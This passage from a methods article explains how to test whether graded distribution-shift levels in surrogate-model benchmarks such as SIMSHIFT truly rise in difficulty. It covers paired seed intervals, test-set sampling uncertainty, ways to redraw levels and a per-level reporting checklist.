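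A designer can therefore use divergence to order shift levels within one dataset, as long as the shift keeps to one direction and every level is measured with the same domain classifier and settings. The measure should also respond to the features that the surrogates use. Tonguz and Taschin's experiment that changed only the traffic mix met most of these conditions, and performance fell as the distance grew. SIMSHIFT's levels within a task come close to meeting them, so the rise in PAD from easy to hard is reasonable evidence for the order of the levels, except where the steps are too small to measure. PAD is much weaker evidence for comparing shifts between tasks, such as a medium heatsink shift and a medium motor shift.

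## Deciding whether the levels stand and redrawing those that do not

Once a benchmark designer has measured the output distances and model errors at every shift level, they can decide whether to keep the labels easy, medium and hard. A reasonable standard is that each level's error must exceed that of the level below it by more than new seeds or new test simulations could explain.

### What a rising row of errors proves

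If the labels had nothing to do with difficulty, errors would still rise from easy to medium to hard one time in six, because three levels can be ordered in six ways. The chance is one in 24 with four levels and one in 120 with five. With three levels, the chance that errors rise in this order on both of two independent tasks is one in 36. Results from two architectures trained on the same simulations aren't independent, because a quirk in the data can affect both.

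When the ranges are nested, the chance that errors rise from level to level is higher than one in six. Suppose a designer tests the beam's straight-line model, fitted between thicknesses 3 and 5, on beams from 2.5 to 3, then from 2 to 3, then from 1.5 to 3. Each target contains the one before and adds thinner beams. Any model whose error grows away from its training range will have rising errors across these targets, so the result was almost certain before the test.

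Nesting also makes the steps between levels look smaller. With nested levels, the average errors rise only from 8.2 to 25.1 to 63.2, because two thirds of the hard target consists of beams from the easier levels. On three separate bands of equal width, the errors are 8.2, 42.1 and 139.3. Separate bands are therefore better, and the size and uncertainty of each step matter more than the number of rows in which the error rises.

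### Seeds and test simulations

The size of a step is uncertain because another seed would produce a different model and another sample of test simulations would produce a different average. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) compared such effects in five case studies from image, text and protein-binding tasks, varying one source of randomness at a time over 200 runs. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and the initial weights generally caused less than half as much. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language models, found about twice as much variance from training as from sampling. A designer can't know in advance which source of variance will be larger for a surrogate, so they have to measure both.

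SIMSHIFT's error bars cover only the variation between seeds. Judging by the published counts and proportions, the heatsink's medium target has about 46 test simulations, and a different set of 46 could give a different average, however many seeds the researchers used. As with the PAD, repeated runs on the same test simulations aren't independent tests. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, runs 60 test items with three seeds each and accounts for this by treating the 180 results as 60 clusters in its statistical test.

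*RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting dangerous currents in beach videos, is a good example of how to report both kinds of uncertainty. It computes its intervals with a bootstrap, redrawing the 71 test videos with replacement 1,000 times and recomputing the score each time. It resamples whole videos because frames from the same video are strongly correlated. For a surrogate, the equivalent unit is a whole simulation, not a mesh point. *RipBench* reports the spread over three seeds in a separate table.

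### An audit with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A designer trains one architecture with five seeds on a fixed source domain, then tests each model on all three targets.

| Seed | Easy | Medium | Hard | Medium minus easy | Hard minus medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
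| 4 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The errors in each row come from the same model, so the designer should take the differences within rows before averaging. The 95% interval for a mean difference d is

d ± t s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of seeds, and t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Both columns of differences have a standard deviation of 0.0158. With five seeds, t is 2.78 and the half-width is 0.02.

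Medium exceeds easy by 0.11, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.13, so the results across seeds support that order. Hard exceeds medium by 0.01, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.03. Because this interval includes zero, the order of medium and hard is not established, even though the three means rise in the order of their labels.

Using the normal distribution's 1.96 instead of 2.78 would make the intervals 29% too narrow. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) uses Student's t for this reason, with eight seeds. Ignoring the pairing here would increase the half-width for hard minus medium from 0.020 to 0.023. If each level has its own source domain, the designer has to train separate models but can still pair them by starting them from the same initial weights.

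Testing more steps between levels raises the chance that at least one will look real when it is not. SIMSHIFT has 13 combinations of task and architecture, each with two steps between neighbouring levels. If none of those 26 steps were real, one or two of their 95% intervals would still be expected to exclude zero by chance. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% error rate among the comparisons. The invented audit has two steps, so each gets a 97.5% interval, and the interval for medium minus easy becomes 0.085 to 0.135.

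If the spread stays the same, 13 seeds would bring the half-width just below 0.01. But if the true difference is 0.01, the interval from 13 new seeds would exclude zero only slightly more than half the time. About 22 seeds would raise that chance to 80%.

An unresolved difference doesn't show that two levels are equally hard. *Refinement Symmetry in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) makes the same point about its own tests. To claim that two levels are equal, the designer must choose in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 0.02, the interval from −0.01 to 0.03 shows neither that the levels differ nor that they are equal. With 13 seeds and the same mean, the interval would run from 0.0004 to 0.0196, which would show that the hard level is harder, but by a negligible amount.

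These intervals don't account for the uncertainty from the choice of test simulations. Suppose the medium and hard test sets have 100 simulations each, and the errors of individual simulations have a standard deviation of 0.08. Sampling then contributes a standard error of 0.011 to the difference, and the seeds contribute 0.007. Together they give a standard error of about 0.013, which widens the interval to roughly −0.02 to 0.04. Extra seeds alone could not bring the half-width below 0.022, so the designer would also need more test simulations to narrow the interval further.

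The computation each remedy requires depends on the task. Setinek and colleagues report an average of 25 seconds of processor time for a rolling simulation and 300 seconds for a forming simulation. A thousand more rolling simulations would take about seven hours on one processor core. Training all three architectures once takes about 7 GPU-hours on rolling and 50 on forming, so training them with 13 seeds would take about 93 GPU-hours on rolling and 645 on forming. These figures assume one fixed source domain and triple if every level has its own source.

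Bouthillier and colleagues recommend a different criterion for comparing two algorithms, the probability that one beats the other in a single run. In the invented data, the hard error is higher than the medium error for three seeds, lower for one and equal for one. Counting the tie as half gives a probability of 70%. A reader who plans to train only one model can tell from this figure how often the levels would appear in the opposite order.

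Rankings from a single run can change with the training seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret more easily. The best variant was the same across three training seeds on only 9 of the 34 metrics.

### When the measurements disagree

Output distances and model errors can point to different orders, and so can two architectures. The table gives a decision for each case.

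| Result | Possible causes | What to check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs farther apart, errors flat | The models extrapolate well, or they already fail on the source | Source errors, and each output field separately | Merge the levels if the differences are negligible, or label them by output distance only |
| Outputs close together, errors higher | The PAD is near its ceiling, the target region is hard in itself, or the source has less training data | A Wasserstein distance, a reference model trained on the target, and equal training sets | Keep the order if the rise survives these checks |
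| Architectures rank the levels differently, with clear intervals | The architectures extrapolate differently | More architectures, and each output field separately | Publish a separate order for each architecture |
| Architectures rank the levels differently, with intervals that include zero | Too few seeds or test simulations | More of whichever contributes more uncertainty | Withhold the order until the intervals are narrower |

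When the outputs and the errors lead to different conclusions about the levels, the levels should usually follow the errors, because the labels are supposed to describe difficulty for models. For example, the medium and hard levels of SIMSHIFT's rolling task have nearly equal PADs, but their order could still be kept for PointNet if its individual runs confirm the rise in error.

### Four ways to redraw the levels

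The simplest remedy is to move the boundary between source and target. The levels keep a simple definition, such as sheets thinner than 3 mm, and the designer can often reuse the simulations. But the dataset's range may be too short. The medium rolling target already reaches the largest thickness reduction in the dataset, so moving it farther out would require new simulations. Lowering the boundary instead would remove training data from the source and make the levels harder to compare.

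Another option is to space the levels by output distance. This needs no trained surrogates, and it corrects for a response that is steeper in some places than others. A Wasserstein or energy distance works better here than the PAD because the PAD has a ceiling, but the spacing then depends on the scale of the output.

A designer can also space the levels by the errors of a reference panel, a fixed set of models trained in a fixed way. This method comes closest to what the labels are meant to describe, but it takes the most compute and makes the levels depend on the chosen models.

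The table shows how much the rules differ for the beam. It lists the target thicknesses that give equal steps in thickness, in the Wasserstein distance from the source deflections (50, 100 and 150), and in the straight line's error (also 50, 100 and 150).

| Spacing rule | Easy | Medium | Hard | Straight line's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps in thickness | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 20, 73, 238 |
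| Equal steps in output distance | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.81 | 23, 67, 114 |
| Equal steps in the panel's error | 2.16 | 1.87 | 1.69 | 50, 100, 150 |

Spacing the levels by output distance gives nearly equal steps in error, even though no model's error was used to choose the thicknesses. It works well here because the straight line's prediction changes slowly as the true deflection climbs, so most of each increase in deflection becomes error. With a model that follows the curve more closely, equal steps in output distance would no longer give nearly equal steps in error.

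The last option is to merge levels that the evidence can't separate. In the invented audit, combining medium and hard with equal weight gives a level whose error exceeds the easy one by 0.115, with an interval over the seeds from about 0.09 to 0.14. The benchmark then has two levels that clearly differ. Merging loses little if the difference between the merged levels is negligible. If the interval for that difference is merely wide, merging may discard a real step, so the designer should first consider whether more runs are feasible.

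All of these changes require fresh evidence, because a designer who tries several boundaries and keeps the one with the largest step is partly selecting for lucky seeds and test simulations. The step will tend to shrink in new runs.

### Keeping some architectures out of the panel

If a designer spaces the levels by the errors of a panel of models, using the same models as evidence for the levels is circular. The panel does worse on the hard level because the designer defined that level as the place where the panel does worse. Spacing the levels this way can also skew comparisons between models. If the boundaries follow GraphSAGE's weaknesses, the benchmark will tend to make GraphSAGE look fragile, while an architecture with different weaknesses may make few errors on the hard level.

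To avoid this, the designer should divide the architectures into two groups before drawing any boundaries. One group forms the panel, and the other is used only to check whether the finished levels increase in difficulty in the same order. The check should also use new seeds and test simulations that were not used to place the boundaries. RipBench makes a similar distinction when it compares models. Its main comparisons use configurations chosen on validation data, and it calls comparisons between configurations chosen by their test scores "optimistic by construction".

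The held-out architectures must differ enough from the panel to test the levels. In the beam example, suppose the panel is the straight line and the held-out model is a straight line in the logarithm of thickness. The held-out model's errors at the panel's three levels are about 44, 90 and 136. These rising errors are weak confirmation of the levels, because the two models are similar and both underestimate thin beams for the same reason. The log-log fit has no error at any of the three levels, so a designer who held out only the line in log thickness would wrongly conclude that the levels apply to models in general.

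SIMSHIFT's three main architectures allow three such checks, each with a different architecture held out. The medium results suggest that some of these checks could fail. On forming, GraphSAGE has a much larger transfer gap than Transolver, so levels spaced by GraphSAGE's errors might barely differ in difficulty for Transolver. If a check fails, the designer can still publish the levels, but should describe them as specific to the architectures in the panel.

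### Splitting by a property instead of a raw parameter

Some datasets have no single parameter to shift. A recorded traffic scene, for example, contains a road layout and a varying number of cars and pedestrians. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) divides the choice of a shift into two functions. A characterisation function turns each scene into a number or vector that describes the property of interest. A splitting function then assigns each scene to the training set or the held-out set. A designer can change either function without changing the other.

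They applied this to about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in which a model has to predict how road users will move. Their three benchmarks hold out different scenes:

- BackgroundAgents counts the road users that human annotators judged irrelevant to the self-driving car. It holds out the 15% of scenes with the highest counts, and tests models on versions with those road users removed.
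- EgoSafeShift scores how relevant each scene is to the car's safety and holds out the top 15%.
- Environments converts each road map into a graph, groups similar graphs into ten clusters, and holds out the clusters that are most clearly separated from the rest.

A uniform split, which assigns scenes at random, is included as a control. The table shows how much each model's error rises from familiar to held-out scenes. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual final positions for the best of six predictions, plus a penalty for low confidence. The naive model receives only the car's own past movement, not the map or other road users.

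| Split | AutoBot | SceneTransformer | Wayformer | MTR | Naive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| BackgroundAgents | 22% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 11% |
| EgoSafeShift | 17% | 8% | 10% | 9% | 3% |
| Environments | 29% | 17% | 8% | 7% | −4% |

All three shifts raise the position errors of the four main models far more than the random split does, but the order of difficulty varies by model, with three different orders among the four. Environments is the hardest shift for AutoBot, the second hardest for SceneTransformer and the easiest for Wayformer and MTR. The order also depends on the error measure. EgoSafeShift has the smallest average rise in position error, but it is the only shift on which the average rate of predicted collisions rises, by 26%. On BackgroundAgents that rate falls by 22%.

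The naive model helps separate a hard shift from a hard region. Removing other road users can't affect its predictions, because it never receives them as input, yet its error on BackgroundAgents rises by 11%. The selected scenes therefore seem harder even before the removal. On Environments, its error falls by 4% while the errors of the other models rise. The held-out roads are mostly long and straight, so they may be inherently easier but unfamiliar to models that rely on the map.

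Navarro and colleagues attribute all the reported differences to the shifts, but they trained each model only once per benchmark. One run isn't enough to support that conclusion, because another seed might have changed the results. The random split gives some idea of the noise. Wayformer's miss rate, the share of scenes in which all its predictions are too far off, rises by 5% on the random split but by only 1% on EgoSafeShift. The rises in Wayformer's position error on EgoSafeShift and Environments differ by two percentage points, which could also be noise.

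They give each model a quality score, which compares its errors with the naive model's, and a stability score, which compares its errors under shift with its own errors on the random split. Ranking the models by quality almost reverses their order by stability. Averaged over the three shifts, the naive model has the highest stability, at 1.03, because it has little accuracy to lose. Wayformer has the highest quality, at 2.80, but its stability is 0.95. A benchmark that reported only the relative loss would favour the naive model.

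*ControlledShifts* has one held-out set per property and no graded levels. A designer could add levels by dividing the safety score at several percentiles, for example by using scenes between the 85th and 90th percentiles as the easy target. The score would then replace the input parameter, and equal steps in it would need the same checks. A characterisation function can make a shift more meaningful, but it can't guarantee that the levels are evenly spaced in difficulty.

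### Shifting two parameters at once

Levels become harder to order when more than one parameter moves. If each of two parameters has an easy, medium and hard shift, there are nine combinations and 36 pairs of combinations. In 27 pairs, one combination has a larger shift in at least one parameter and a smaller shift in neither, so a designer can predict which should be harder. In the other nine, one combination has the larger shift in one parameter but the smaller shift in the other, so the designer can tell which is harder only by comparing the errors.

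Setinek and colleagues report that, on hot rolling, every architecture has a larger gap in nRMSE when the surface temperature shifts along with the thickness reduction. This holds for the best adapted model of each architecture, but not for every unadapted model. The table compares the unadapted models under both shifts.

| Architecture | Gap, one parameter | Gap, two parameters | Target temperature error, one parameter (K) | Target temperature error, two parameters (K) |
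|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.237 | 0.250 | 3.9 | 14.0 |
| PointNet | 0.270 | 0.264 | 5.1 | 15.7 |
| Transolver | 0.913 | 1.024 | 21.1 | 50.2 |

PointNet's gap is slightly smaller under the joint shift. The changes for all three architectures are less than one standard error over the seeds, so the nRMSE doesn't establish that the joint shift is harder for unadapted models. The temperature errors, however, rise to between 2.4 and 3.6 times their earlier values, and the relative error in plastic strain along the centre line roughly doubles for GraphSAGE and PointNet.

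The nRMSE may not reflect this partly because it averages several fields and partly because each experiment normalises the fields with its own source training data. The joint shift is clearly harder for someone who needs the temperature field, but the published nRMSE can't show whether it ranks above or below the one-parameter levels.

A shift in surface temperature alone would make the results easier to interpret. With the errors for no shift, each single shift and both together, all scored with the same normalisation, a designer could calculate the interaction as

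E(both) − E(reduction only) − E(temperature only) + E(neither).

A value near zero would mean that the two effects roughly add up. A large positive value would mean that the combination is harder than the two separate effects added together, which would justify giving it its own level.

### What to publish for each level

A reader should be able to check a label without repeating the whole experiment. For each level, a benchmark should publish:

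- the exact source and target ranges, the number of training, validation and test simulations, and how evenly they cover the ranges;
- how the designer chose the boundary, which models influenced that choice, and which architectures stayed out of it;
- the output distance with its uncertainty, the fields and scale it uses, and, for a PAD, the classifier, class balance and test-set size;
- the source and target errors of every run, by architecture, seed and output field, along with the statistics used for normalisation;
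- the errors of the same architectures on a random split, and of reference models trained on the target;
- the difference in error from the level below, with an interval that covers both seeds and test simulations, and the margin below which the designer considers a difference negligible;
- the architectures and output fields for which the order is established, and those for which it is reversed or still unresolved.
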